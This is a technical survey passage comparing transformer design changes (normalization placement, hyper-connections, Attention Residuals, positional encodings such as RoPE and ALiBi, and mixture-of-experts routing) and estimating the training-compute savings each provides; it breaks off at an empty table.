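The original transformer normalized the residual stream after each addition, an arrangement called post-norm. Most later language models use pre-norm, which normalizes only the input to each attention or MLP layer and adds one more normalization before the output layer:

- Post-norm: x_(l+1) = Norm(x_l + F(x_l))
- Pre-norm: x_(l+1) = x_l + F(Norm(x_l))

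Post-norm shrinks the gradient on the direct path. At the start of training, x and F(x) are about the same size and uncorrelated, so their sum is about √2 times as long as either. Normalization scales the sum back down, and the gradient on the direct path shrinks by the same factor. After 24 layers, only about 1/4,000 of that gradient is left, so the early layers have to rely on the gradient that comes through the attention and MLP layers. Pre-norm doesn't normalize the direct path, so the gradient there doesn't shrink.

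Ruibin Xiong and colleagues (2020) showed that in a model with K layers and width d, the gradient of the last MLP's weights is at most of order d√(ln d) with post-norm and d√(ln d / K) with pre-norm. For 24 layers, the second bound is about five times smaller. The difference comes from the last normalization, whose derivative is inversely proportional to the length of its input. Each layer of a pre-norm model adds a contribution of similar size, so the final vector is about √K times as long as one contribution, and the last normalization reduces the gradient by that factor. A post-norm model begins training with large gradients near the output, where a high learning rate can destabilize training, so it depends on warmup. Their pre-norm models trained without warmup. The argument applies most directly to SGD, since Adam largely cancels out the gradient's overall size.

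In the same small transformer, Gundlach and colleagues found that moving from post-norm to pre-norm, with RMSNorm in both cases, saved 1.87×. This was the largest gain from any change they tested within the transformer, but it may not carry over to other models. Xiong's analysis implies that the difference grows with depth, and a model of that size in their series has only about four layers. But their rolled-back transformer also uses post-norm, and its total disadvantage was only 1.33× by the fitted curves, so the 1.87× probably includes a penalty for putting post-norm into a recipe designed around pre-norm.

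Pre-norm has its own weakness, which Moonshot AI's Kimi team describes in *Attention Residuals* (2026). The magnitude of the residual stream grows with every layer, while each layer receives an input of fixed magnitude. Later layers must therefore produce increasingly large outputs to have the same influence, and the contributions of early layers make up a shrinking share of the total. Most of the recent designs try to reduce this dilution while keeping the clean gradient path.

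### Stability and query-key normalization

A change that makes training more stable can save compute by allowing a higher learning rate or by preventing a run from failing. Small experiments at a fixed learning rate don't measure either benefit.

Yandex, the Russian technology company, had such a problem while developing a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the loss jumped sharply as the outputs of the expert MLPs grew during a preliminary run at the learning rate predicted from smaller models. The smaller models had shown no such instability. The team tried Gated RMSNorm, which multiplies each normalized entry by a learned factor between 0 and 1. It worked only with other changes, and its extra matrices slowed training by about 5 percent. A small penalty on large expert outputs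 solved the problem without that slowdown. A test on the smaller models would have shown a multiplier of about 1× for the penalty, although the large run needed it to use the chosen learning rate.

Query-key normalization (QK-norm) controls the match scores in attention. It applies RMSNorm to every query q and key k before comparing them. Without it, nothing limits the score q·k/√m. If one score gets about 20 ahead of the rest, attention gives that token practically all the weight. Small changes to the scores then barely affect the output, so almost no gradient reaches the query and key matrices. After RMSNorm with γ = 1, no score can exceed √m, which is 8 for 64-dimensional vectors. A learned γ can raise that limit, but only gradually. Google researchers adopted QK-norm in 2023 for an image transformer with 22 billion parameters, after models with about 8 billion parameters had diverged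 with extremely large attention scores.

QK-norm also seems to help models that are already stable. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, a Tencent study, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained every variant with the same recipe. At 1.2 billion parameters, QK-norm raised the average on 12 benchmarks from 48.3 to 48.8 percent, and three seeds of each version support a small gain. At 3 billion parameters, the average rose from 49.9 to 51.3 percent, with one seed each. All these runs used a peak learning rate of 0.0003, so they can't show whether QK-norm would have allowed a higher one. The Yandex model normalizes queries and keys in all its attention layers.

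### Sandwich norms, hybrid norms and no norms

Sandwich normalization keeps pre-norm and also normalizes each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, giving x + Norm(F(Norm(x))). This prevents any layer from adding an unexpectedly large vector. Ming Ding and colleagues introduced it in 2021 to stabilize CogView, an image generator with 4 billion parameters, not to save compute. The extra arithmetic is negligible. In the Tencent tests, it raised the benchmark average by 0.5 points at 1.2 billion parameters and 1.0 point at 3 billion, but with only one seed at each size. Google reported in 2024 that its Gemma 2 models normalize both the input and the output of each layer.

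HybridNorm, which Zhijian Zhuo and colleagues proposed in 2025, normalizes the queries, keys and values inside attention and uses post-norm for the MLP. They reported better results than with either standard placement, on dense models of about a billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with about 7 billion in total. Zhao and colleagues tested a slightly different version, with ordinary pre-norm for attention. At 1.2 billion parameters, it scored second-best of all their variants, 0.7 points above the baseline. At 3 billion, it diverged with all three seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. A multiplier measured on the smaller model would not have revealed this problem. A lower learning rate, a longer warmup or the original attention design might have prevented it.

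Other researchers have tried removing normalization altogether. Jiachen Zhu and colleagues noticed that layer normalization in trained transformers acts much like an S-shaped curve, leaving ordinary values nearly proportional and squashing extreme ones. In 2025 they proposed Dynamic Tanh, which applies such a curve directly:

DyT(x) = γ · tanh(αx) + β

Here α is a single learned number. The formula needs no average over the vector, so each entry can be processed separately. In Llama-style models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens, Dynamic Tanh matched RMSNorm's loss to within 0.01. The developers also reported that it cut the training time of the 7-billion-parameter model by about 8 percent.

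That is a gain of about 1.09× in time, if the losses are equal. At 7 billion parameters, the losses were 1.60 for Dynamic Tanh and 1.59 for RMSNorm. With the exponent of 0.05 that Qiu and colleagues used for total loss, this difference corresponds to about 13 percent of compute, which is more than the time saved. But the losses are rounded to two decimals, which is too coarse to tell whether Dynamic Tanh saves compute overall. A successor called Derf, from an overlapping team, replaces tanh with the error function, another S-shaped curve, and adds a learned shift. Its developers reported that it beat both layer normalization and Dynamic Tanh on images, but only matched layer normalization on a GPT-2-sized language model.

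### Hyper-connections

Defa Zhu and colleagues at ByteDance proposed hyper-connections in 2024. They replace the single residual stream with n parallel streams, usually four. If the rows of the matrix X are the streams, each layer performs the update

X_(l+1) = R · X_l + pᵀ · F(a · X_l).

The *n* numbers in *a* determine how much the layer reads from each stream, the *n* numbers in *p* determine how much of its output it writes to each, and the *n*-by-*n* matrix *R* mixes the streams. The model computes these coefficients partly from the current token, so they can vary between tokens. The attention and MLP layers keep their original width, so the FLOP count hardly changes. The developers reported that a mixture-of-experts model with about 1 billion active parameters out of 7 billion converged 1.8 times as fast as with ordinary residual connections.

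Zhao and colleagues found the opposite. In their tests, hyper-connections lowered the benchmark average by 2.0 points at 1.2 billion parameters, and training diverged at 3 billion. However, they tested a simplified two-stream design in which the second stream keeps a running average of the layers' outputs. It has neither the learned reading weights a nor the mixing matrix R. Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek (*mHC*, 2025) found that R alone lowered the loss by 0.022, compared with 0.027 for the complete design. The Tencent version lacks the part that contributes most, so its failure is weak evidence against the original.

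DeepSeek found a problem with R. The signal in a deep network passes through the product of all the mixing matrices, and nothing stops that product from growing or shrinking too much. An average amplification of 14 percent per layer compounds to a factor of about 3,000 after 60 layers. Xie and colleagues measured peak amplification of about 3,000 in a model with 27 billion parameters, whose loss jumped at around step 12,000. Using four streams also increases memory traffic, from 3 to about 34 numbers per layer for each entry of the original residual vector.

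Their solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), forces R to be doubly stochastic: no entry is negative, and every row and column sums to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, and the streams' total stays the same. For example, a matrix with rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) turns streams with values 3 and 1 into 2.4 and 1.6. As *cmHC* (2026) explains, such a matrix cannot amplify the signal. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so this holds at any depth. The model obtains R by exponentiating a matrix of learned scores and then dividing the rows and columns by their sums 20 times. With optimized software and four streams, DeepSeek measured a 6.7 percent increase in training time.

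Later work has mostly refined the constraint. *oHC* (2026) points out that 20 rounds of rescaling satisfy it only approximately. *mHC-lite* (Yang and Gao, 2026) instead builds R as a weighted average of permutation matrices, which only reorder the streams. This makes R exactly doubly stochastic. Yang and Gao report performance equal to or better than mHC's, and faster training in a simple implementation.

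The most useful outside test comes from the Kimi team, which compared mHC with its own design. At five model sizes, mHC lowered the loss by 0.019 to 0.026. Using the scaling exponent of 0.057 that the team fitted to its baseline, those reductions correspond to compute savings of 1.21× to 1.29×. After accounting for DeepSeek's time overhead, the savings are roughly 1.13× to 1.21×, well below the original claim of 1.8×.

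It is less clear which deployed models use these designs. Zhao and colleagues say that DeepSeek-V3 used hyper-connections, but DeepSeek's own mHC paper cites DeepSeek-V3 as an example of the ordinary residual connection.

### Attention Residuals

The Kimi team's Attention Residuals (AttnRes) let each layer choose which earlier layers to read. An ordinary residual stream simply adds up all previous outputs, much as an LSTM compresses all previous tokens into one state. AttnRes replaces the sum with attention over depth. If v_0 is the token's initial vector and v_i is the output of layer i, then layer l receives

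Σ α_i · v_i, with α_i = exp(w_l · RMSNorm(v_i)) / Σ exp(w_l · RMSNorm(v_j)),

where both sums run over the starting vector and all earlier layers. The query w_l is a learned vector that stays the same for every token, but the weights still vary between tokens because the layer outputs do. RMSNorm prevents layers with large outputs from dominating. All the queries must start at zero, so that training begins with an equal-weight average.

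The full version has to store the output of every earlier layer. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) and *Depth Memory* (2026), which develop the idea further, identify this as its main drawback. The Kimi team's remedy, Block AttnRes, divides the layers into about eight blocks, adds up the outputs within each block in the usual way, and applies attention only to the block totals. It needs about a sixth of the memory traffic of mHC. Its training overhead was below 4 percent when the model's layers were spread over several groups of chips, and it slowed text generation by less than 2 percent.

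The team trained mixture-of-experts models at five sizes and fitted a curve to each design's results. To match Block AttnRes at about 4.8 × 10^20 FLOPs, the baseline would need 1.25 times as much compute. All variants used the hyperparameters that worked best for the baseline, so the estimate is conservative. The table converts the individual losses the same way as for mHC.

| Active parameters | Block AttnRes | Full AttnRes | mHC |
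|---|---|---|---|
| 194 million | 1.22× | 1.34× | 1.26× |
| 241 million | 1.20× | 1.22× | 1.27× |
| 296 million | 1.21× | 1.27× | 1.24× |
| 436 million | 1.22× | 1.34× | 1.21× |
| 528 million | 1.31× | 1.32× | 1.29× |

The gains show no clear trend with size, although the range of sizes is narrow. The team concludes that the full version beats mHC, but their losses differ by at most 0.010, and mHC has the lower loss at one size. Seed noise could account for much of the difference.

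Another experiment suggests a larger gain. The team tried 25 combinations of depth, width and number of attention heads at a fixed 6.5 × 10^19 FLOPs, and AttnRes had a lower loss than the baseline in every one. The best baseline reached a loss of 1.847 and the best AttnRes model 1.802, a gap equivalent to about 1.5× the compute by the same rough conversion. The best AttnRes model was deeper and narrower than the best baseline, and such models generate text more slowly.

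Part of the gain doesn't depend on choosing different layers for different tokens. In a 16-block model, the full version lowered the loss by 0.029, and 0.017 of that remained when the team replaced the attention weights with fixed learned ones. Yet DenseFormer, an earlier design that also combines layers with fixed learned weights, showed no gain in the same comparison or in the Tencent study. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) gives different parts of the vector their own weights over depth. The Kimi team had tried this with 16 parts and found it worse by 0.006.

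For a larger test, the team trained two models with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The one with Block AttnRes equalled or beat the other on all 15 benchmarks. The largest gain was 7.5 points on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but that is only about 15 of its 198 questions. Raschka notes, in an explainer also titled *Attention Residuals*, that this experiment was separate from the Kimi Linear model Moonshot released at this size, which uses ordinary residual connections.

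The Tencent study contradicts these results. Zhao and colleagues found that at 1.2 billion parameters, AttnRes raised the loss by 13 percent and lowered the benchmark average by 6.1 points. At 3 billion, it lowered the average by 6.7 points. They did not tune the training recipe for AttnRes, and they started its queries at small random values instead of zero. The random start alone probably did little harm, because they also divided the scores by √d, about 45 in their smaller model, which kept the starting weights within a few percent of equal. The division may have mattered more, since it makes the weights 45 times less sensitive to the queries, so the model would learn more slowly which layers to use. They also used dense models and AdamW, while the Kimi team's models were all mixtures of experts.

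Yandex's results support the Kimi team's. In models with 5 billion to 15 billion parameters, Block AttnRes lowered the loss by about 0.017 and raised scores on a difficult knowledge test by about 3 points. If the losses were near 1.7, as in the Kimi experiments, that is a compute gain of about 1.2×. Yandex then used Block AttnRes in its released 80-billion-parameter model, which it first trained on 17.5 trillion tokens. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* doesn't isolate the effect at that size, because the comparison also changed the attention layers. Still, Yandex had no stake in the method and was choosing a design for its own product, so its result is better evidence than a single untuned test. A gain of about 1.2× is plausible for large mixture-of-experts models, but the only independent result for dense models is negative.

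## Positional encodings

Attention by itself ignores word order, so a transformer needs another way to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Most designs use a positional encoding, which gives the model each token's position. Estimates of the compute saving from the most common one, rotary position embedding (RoPE), range from no clear gain to 1.9×. Encodings also differ in how well they handle texts longer than those seen in training, a separate benefit that is harder to express as a multiplier.

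### Why attention ignores order

The attention formula doesn't include token positions, so the weighted sum of the values is the same whatever order the tokens come in. The MLP can't recover the order because it processes each token separately.

The causal mask, which stops each token from attending to later ones, gives a transformer some information about token order even without positional encodings. In the first layer, the last token's output doesn't depend on the order of the tokens before it, but those tokens' outputs do, because each can attend only to itself and its predecessors. The second layer attends to these outputs, so its output for the last token can depend on order. The mask can also reveal absolute position. If a layer spreads its attention evenly, a distinctive first token gets a weight of 1/10 at position 10 and 1/100 at position 100. *Latent Positional Information is in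 the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that even a causal transformer with random weights carries information about position, and that deeper transformers carry more.

Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, tested how well language models work when only the causal mask indicates word order. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was 13.10 without any positional encoding and 13.05 with a learned one. The difference in loss is 0.004, which could easily be seed noise. Shuffling the tokens before a given word raised the loss on that word from about 4 to about 11 in the model without an encoding, so that model was using word order. Models like BERT, which fill in missing words using the text on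 both sides, have no causal mask. One such model reached a perplexity of 4.06 with a learned encoding and 147 without.

### Absolute and relative encodings

Absolute encodings add a vector p_m to the token vector x_m at position m, before the first block:

- Learned: p_m is row m of a table with one trainable vector per position
- Sinusoidal: p_(m,2i) = sin(m/10000^(2i/d)) and p_(m,2i+1) = cos(m/10000^(2i/d))

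Here d is the model's width and i is the index of each pair of entries. The original transformer used the sinusoidal version, and GPT-3 used a learned table. A learned table has no entries for positions beyond the training length.

If W stands for the combined query and key matrices, adding positions turns each attention score into a sum of four terms:

(x_m + p_m)ᵀ W (x_n + p_n) = x_mᵀWx_n + x_mᵀWp_n + p_mᵀWx_n + p_mᵀWp_n.

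The last three terms involve absolute positions. The model therefore has to learn that "the previous word" means the same thing at position 10 as at position 1,000. Relative encodings avoid this by putting the distance m − n directly into the score:

- Shaw and colleagues (2018): q_m · (k_n + a_(m−n))
- T5, a Google model: q_m · k_n + b_(m−n)
- ALiBi: q_m · k_n − r · (m − n)

The vectors a and the numbers b are learned, and all distances beyond some limit share one value. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) introduced ALiBi (attention with linear biases), in which the slope r is fixed in advance rather than learned for each attention head (one of several parallel attention operations in a layer). With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. For a token 20 positions back, the steepest head lowers the score by 10, which multiplies the token's weight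 by about 0.00005 before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. The flattest head multiplies it by 0.92.

### Rotary embeddings

RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RoFormer*, rotates the queries and keys instead of adding anything to them. Suppose that each has only two entries. RoPE turns the query at position m through the angle mθ and the key at position n through nθ. The matrix R_m for the first rotation has rows (cos mθ, −sin mθ) and (sin mθ, cos mθ). The score becomes

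(R_m q) · (R_n k) = qᵀ R_mᵀ R_n k = qᵀ R_(n−m) k.

Transposing a rotation matrix reverses the rotation, so R_mᵀR_n turns a vector forward by nθ and back by mθ. The net rotation is (n − m)θ, which depends only on the distance between the tokens. Shifting both tokens by the same number of positions turns both vectors equally and leaves the angle between them unchanged.

For example, let θ be 30 degrees, q = (2, 0) and k = (3, 0). With the query at position 5 and the key at position 3, the rotated vectors are (−1.73, 1) and (0, 3), and the score is 3. With the query at 15 and the key at 13, the vectors are (0, 2) and (2.60, 1.5), and the score is still 3. If the distance grows to three, with the query at 6 and the key at 3, the vectors are (−2, 0) and (0, 3), and the score is 0.

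Real attention heads have more entries, so RoPE splits them into pairs and rotates each pair at its own rate. In a head with h entries, pair i turns by θ_i = 10000^(−2(i−1)/h) radians per token. With 64 entries, the fastest pair completes a turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 47,000. *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that different entries therefore respond to distance on different scales. RoPE acts in every attention layer and does not rotate the values.

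The rotations take only a few operations per entry. EleutherAI's 2021 report *Rotary Embeddings* found that the rotations lengthened running time by 1 to 3 percent with optimized code. The overhead depends heavily on the software. In the code that Press and colleagues used, RoPE made training about 30 percent slower, though they later learned that a better version would reduce this to 2 percent. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) still describes the overhead of existing implementations as non-negligible and proposes an equivalent form that uses only matrix operations.

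### How much compute RoPE saves

The published estimates use different baselines, model sizes and context lengths.

| Source | Compared with | Parameters | Context, in tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Sinusoidal | 3.6 million | 128 | 1.44× |
| EleutherAI | Learned | 1.4 billion | 2,048 in the GPT-3 recipe it followed | about 1.3× |
| EleutherAI | T5 bias | 1.4 billion | same | 1.1× to 1.2× |
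| Sanderson and colleagues, from the literature | BERT | 110 million | 512 | 1.7× |
| Sanderson and colleagues, own runs | Learned | about 50 million | 1,024 in standard GPT-2 | 1.87× |
| Sanderson and colleagues, own runs | Learned | about 110 million | same | 1.35× |
| Press and colleagues | Sinusoidal | 247 million | 512 to 3,072 | no clear gain |

Gundlach and colleagues measured RoPE's 1.44× gain in the same small tests as their other single-component gains. They expect it to depend on sequence length, which they did not vary. At 20 tokens per parameter, their runs used about 72 million tokens, so RoPE saved at most 22 million. If that saving did not grow with longer runs, it would be about 0.1 percent of a 20-billion-token run.

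EleutherAI's results suggest that the gain from RoPE lasts beyond early training. After about 8 billion tokens, its 1.4-billion-parameter models had losses of 2.173 with RoPE, 2.223 with the T5 bias and 2.240 with learned embeddings. By the Chinchilla formula, the model with learned embeddings would need about 1.4 times as many tokens to match RoPE's loss, roughly in line with the reported 30 percent. A 125-million-parameter model with RoPE still had a loss 0.05 lower than one with learned embeddings after 30 billion tokens.

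Gundlach and colleagues call their figure of 44 percent consistent with the 10 to 30 percent gain in EleutherAI's report, but it is outside that range. EleutherAI's comparisons also did not include sinusoidal embeddings, which are a slightly stronger baseline than learned ones. In experiments by Haviv and colleagues, the loss with sinusoidal embeddings was lower than with learned ones by 0.025 at 125 million parameters and by 0.009 at 1.3 billion.

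The 1.7× figure does not measure RoPE's effect. Sanderson and colleagues divided BERT's 110 million parameters by 65 million, the size they give for RoFormer, and treated the two models as equally good after the same number of steps. But Su and colleagues report no model of that size. They replaced the positional encoding in the standard BERT, which would leave its size almost unchanged. They also modified the original base transformer for translation, which had 65 million parameters, so Sanderson and colleagues may have taken the number from there. The two models were also not equally good, since RoFormer scored higher than BERT on three of six language tasks and lower on the other three.

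The runs by Sanderson and colleagues are better evidence, but their baseline had no layer normalization, and their multipliers don't reliably show how the gain changes with model size. RoPE lowered the best loss by 0.074 on the smaller model and by 0.144 on the larger one, yet the multiplier fell from 1.87× to 1.35×. This can happen because the multiplier ignores any improvement beyond the baseline's final loss. The model size is also uncertain, since *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a summary by a team member, gives it as about 165 million parameters.

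On Wikipedia text, Press and colleagues found almost identical perplexities for RoPE and sinusoidal embeddings: 20.07 and 20.05 with 512 tokens of context, 19.33 and 19.34 with 1,024, and 18.57 and 18.67 with 3,072. These differences are all smaller than the standard deviation between sinusoidal runs, which was 0.24. But they trained on the same 103 million tokens 205 times, with settings that suited the sinusoidal model. With so much repetition, faster learning may no longer lower the final loss.

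The best supported of these estimates is a gain of about 1.3× over learned embeddings, because it comes from the largest model and from text with little or no repetition. None of these studies compares RoPE with sinusoidal embeddings under similar conditions.

### ALiBi and longer texts

Press and colleagues designed ALiBi mainly to let developers train models on short texts and use them on long ones. They trained models on 512 tokens at a time and measured perplexity on longer passages.

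| Length of test passages | Sinusoidal | RoPE | T5 bias | ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 20.05 | 20.07 | 19.65 | 19.73 |
| 712 | 24.86 | 19.79 | 19.10 | 19.14 |
| 1,012 | 43.54 | 21.37 | 18.79 | 18.73 |
| 2,512 | 132.41 | 31.58 | 20.41 | 18.41 |
| 12,512 | 373.17 | 69.70 | 64.94 | 18.31 |

Sinusoidal embeddings failed almost immediately and RoPE failed after a few hundred extra tokens, while ALiBi kept improving slightly. RoPE's failure contradicts Sanderson and colleagues' description of it as a step improvement in context length, at least for RoPE without further changes.

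A stable perplexity does not prove that the model uses distant text. The test cut the text into separate passages, and the first tokens of each passage are harder to predict because they have little context. These tokens make up a smaller share of longer passages, so average perplexity falls even if the model ignores everything more than a few hundred tokens back. Press and colleagues found that this effect explains most of ALiBi's improvement on longer passages.

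*Train Short, Test Long* also reports a test with overlapping passages, in which nearly every token had at least 2,560 tokens of context. The ALiBi model trained on 512 tokens had a perplexity of 18.30 in this test, worse than the 17.95 of a sinusoidal model trained on 3,072. With separate passages, the ALiBi model had done better, with 18.40 against 18.67. An ALiBi model trained on 3,072 tokens did better than both in the overlapping test, at 16.97, so on this small dataset ALiBi also helped when the training and test lengths were the same.

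That second advantage varies with context and model size. In Haviv and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter models, ALiBi's lead over sinusoidal embeddings grew from 0.013 in loss with 256 tokens of context to 0.045 with 2,048. Using the exponent of 0.05 for total loss, the compute saving rose from about 1.1× to 1.4×. With context fixed at 1,024 tokens, the saving fell from about 1.6× at 125 million parameters to 1.3× at 1.3 billion. But Press and colleagues found no advantage at equal length for a model of the same size trained on a different text collection.

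### Stretching RoPE

RoPE fails on long texts partly because its slow pairs reach angles that never occurred in training. In a 64-entry head, the slowest pair turns by only about 31 degrees over 4,096 tokens, but by 125 degrees over 16,384. Developers can avoid unfamiliar angles by changing the rotation rates and then training briefly on longer texts. A later guide by EleutherAI covers three common methods, here for a context s times as long:

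- Position interpolation divides every position by s. All angles stay within the familiar range, but neighbouring tokens become harder to tell apart.
- NTK-aware scaling raises the base of 10,000 to 10,000 · s^(h/(h−2)). For s = 4 and h = 64, the new base is about 42,000. The fastest pair keeps its speed, the slowest turns four times as slowly, and the others fall in between.
- YaRN leaves pairs unchanged if they complete many turns within the original context, divides the rates of pairs that complete less than one turn by s, and blends the two rules for the rest. It also makes the attention weights slightly more concentrated.

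The 2023 YaRN paper reported extending Llama 2's context window from 4,096 to about 64,000 tokens with 400 further training steps, using less than about 0.1 percent as much data as the original training.

Many developers train in BFloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two to three significant digits. *When Precision Meets Position* reports that, because of rounding in this format, RoPE no longer encodes purely relative positions, that the error grows with context length, and that the first token contributes much of it.

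### What current models use

RoPE is now the standard choice. Chen and colleagues describe it as a core component of modern transformers for language, images and three-dimensional data. Some recent models mix RoPE layers with layers that have no positional encoding. Meta's Llama 4 (2025) alternates between the two kinds of layer, and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 (2025) leaves RoPE out of every fourth layer. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear uses no positional encoding in its full-attention layers and relies on the recurrent layers between them to encode token order.

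The argument for mixing layers with and without RoPE is that those with it can track nearby word order, while those without it find distant tokens by content alone and have no rotation angles that could fall outside the range seen in training. Haviv and colleagues measured nearly equal perplexities with and without positional encodings, so leaving out some encodings plausibly does little harm. But they tested contexts of at most 2,048 tokens, so their results can't show whether leaving some out helps with very long ones.

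### Usable context as a compute multiplier

A single multiplier cannot express a gain in usable context, because the multiplier depends on both the test length and the baseline's training length. The largest experiment by Press and colleagues, with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, yields three different multipliers for ALiBi.

When both models were trained and tested on 1,024 tokens, ALiBi's perplexity was 9.16 and the sinusoidal model's was 9.15, a compute gain of about 1×, or essentially no saving. When tested on 2,048 tokens, the ALiBi model trained on 1,024 reached a given perplexity 11 percent faster on average than a sinusoidal model trained on 2,048, because shorter sequences take less time to process. This gain depends on when training stops. After equal training time, ALiBi's perplexity was 8.92 and the sinusoidal model's was 9.01. After the same number of steps, the sinusoidal model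 had the lower perplexity, at 8.83, but it took about 14 percent longer to train.

If the baseline is trained only on sequences of 1,024 tokens, its perplexity on 2,048-token passages is 48.85. More training at the shorter length would not expose it to the later positions, so it may not catch up with any amount of compute, and the multiplier is undefined. Extending Llama 2's context window with YaRN is a similar case. It saves no training compute on short texts, but it makes the window 16 times as long.

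## Mixture-of-experts

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) transformer replaces the MLP in most of its blocks with several MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The model can therefore have many more parameters without doing much more arithmetic per token. Estimates of the compute this saves range from less than 2× to 20×. Researchers differ in what they hold equal when they compare MoE transformers with ordinary ones, and in what share of the experts they use for each token.

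### How the router chooses

Each MoE layer has a router, a small matrix with one row r_i for each of its E experts. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, describe a common version, which for a token vector x works in four steps:

1. Score every expert: s_i = sigmoid(r_i · x), a number between 0 and 1.
2. Select the set T of the K experts with the highest s_i + b_i, where b_i is a balancing bias.
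3. Calculate weights for the selected experts: p_i = s_i / Σ s_j, summing over T.
4. Add up their outputs: y = Σ p_i · f_i(x), where f_i is expert i.

Suppose K is 2 and four experts score 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.10. With no biases, the router selects the first two and gives them weights of 0.55 and 0.45. If the second expert's bias has fallen to −0.08, its selection score is 0.42 and the third expert replaces it. The new weights, 0.57 and 0.43, come from the original scores, so the bias affects only which experts run.

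The biases are needed because routing tends to reinforce itself. An expert learns only from the tokens it receives, so one that does slightly better early in training gets more tokens and improves further, while others learn almost nothing. After each training step, the program lowers the biases of overused experts and raises those of underused ones.

An older remedy adds a penalty to the loss, proportional to E · Σ F_i · P_i, where F_i is the share of tokens sent to expert i and P_i is its average routing probability. Perfect balance gives 1, and sending every token to one expert with certainty gives E. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) found in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* that a router can lower this penalty while the imbalance grows, which they call Token Gerrymandering. For example, one of two experts could receive 60 percent of the tokens with a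 probability just above 0.5 for each, and have a much lower probability for the rest, so that its average is only 0.4. The penalty is then 2 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.96, which is lower than at perfect balance.

### Counting total and active parameters

Ling-mini-beta, a model from the Chinese company Ant Group, shows how far the two counts can diverge. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists 20 blocks, a width of 2,048, and 384 experts per MoE layer. Each token uses 12 of these experts, plus one shared expert. Each expert has three 2,048-by-384 matrices, or 2.36 million parameters. These dimensions give the published parameter total if the first block has an ordinary MLP and the other 19 have experts.

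| Part | Total parameters | Used for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, 20 blocks | 210 million | 210 million |
| Ordinary MLP, 1 block | 31 million | 31 million |
| Routers, 19 blocks | 15 million | 15 million |
| Experts, 19 blocks | 17.26 billion | 583 million |
| Sum, without token vectors | 17.5 billion | 0.84 billion |

At 6 FLOPs per active parameter, training takes about 5 billion FLOPs per token, compared with 105 billion for a dense model of 17.5 billion parameters. Doubling the experts to 768 would raise the total to about 35 billion parameters but increase the compute per token by less than 2 percent, all of it in the routers.

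### Early speedups and the 2× cap

William Fedus, Barret Zoph and Noam Shazeer of Google introduced the Switch Transformer in 2021. It activates one expert per layer for each token. They reported that a version with 64 experts trained about seven times as fast as T5-Base, a dense model with the same FLOPs per token. The speedup was 2.5× against T5-Large, a larger dense model that a developer could have trained instead and that uses 3.5 times as many FLOPs per token. Sharan Narang and colleagues, also at Google, found in the same year that expert layers were among the few changes to the transformer that clearly helped.

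Gundlach and colleagues estimated the training gain from mixture-of-experts (MoE) by reviewing earlier studies rather than running their own tests. They put the gain over dense transformers at no more than 2× and treated it as the same at every scale. One of their sources, on image models, reports slightly less than 2×, and another suggests substantially less. They excluded a larger gain reported for OLMoE, an open MoE model, because that comparison did not use equal compute.

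The most relevant source for mixture-of-experts (MoE) language models is *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025), which holds both total parameters and training compute equal. MoE models with about 2 billion parameters did best when each token used 20 percent of the parameters. The best one had an error 0.0064 bits per character lower than a dense model trained with the same compute, and 0.0049 higher than a dense model trained with 1.8 times as much. Interpolating between the two dense models gives a compute gain of about 1.4×. On every type of benchmark, the best MoE model with 7 billion parameters beat a dense model trained with 1.9 times as much compute.

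These gains required more data. At 20 percent activation, the 2-billion-parameter model needed 4.6 times as many tokens as the dense one to use the same compute. Li and colleagues also repeated a smaller dataset so that both models trained on the same text. The 7-billion-parameter MoE model still had lower prediction error than the dense one, but its score on MMLU, a four-option test of knowledge, fell from 32.9 to 24.6 percent, about what guessing would give.

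Holding total parameters equal suits a developer who is short of memory, but it rules out the main way MoE models save compute, which is to add parameters that most tokens don't use. Li and colleagues' results are therefore closer to a lower limit on the gain than an upper one. Chu and colleagues did not hold total parameters equal, and their estimates for NESTOR imply a gain of about 3.4× for an ordinary MoE model over a dense transformer.

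### A formula for the gain

Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models to find out how an MoE model's design affects its compute-equivalent gain over a dense model, which they call efficiency leverage. They first found the best learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of data for dense and MoE models separately. MoE models need larger batches because each expert sees only a fraction of the tokens.

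The fitted formula depends on the activation ratio A (the share of experts each token uses), the training compute C, and the granularity G, which is twice the model's width divided by an expert's width. Leaving out a constant that has no practical effect, it is

gain = (A + 0.0163)^(−k), with k = 0.0761 · log₁₀C − 1.23 + 0.117 · log₂G − 0.0167 · (log₂G)².

With these logarithm bases, the formula reproduces the published prediction of over 7× at 10^22 FLOPs. The table gives its results for G = 12, which is near the best value.

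| Share of experts used | 10^18 FLOPs | 10^20 | 10^22 | 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
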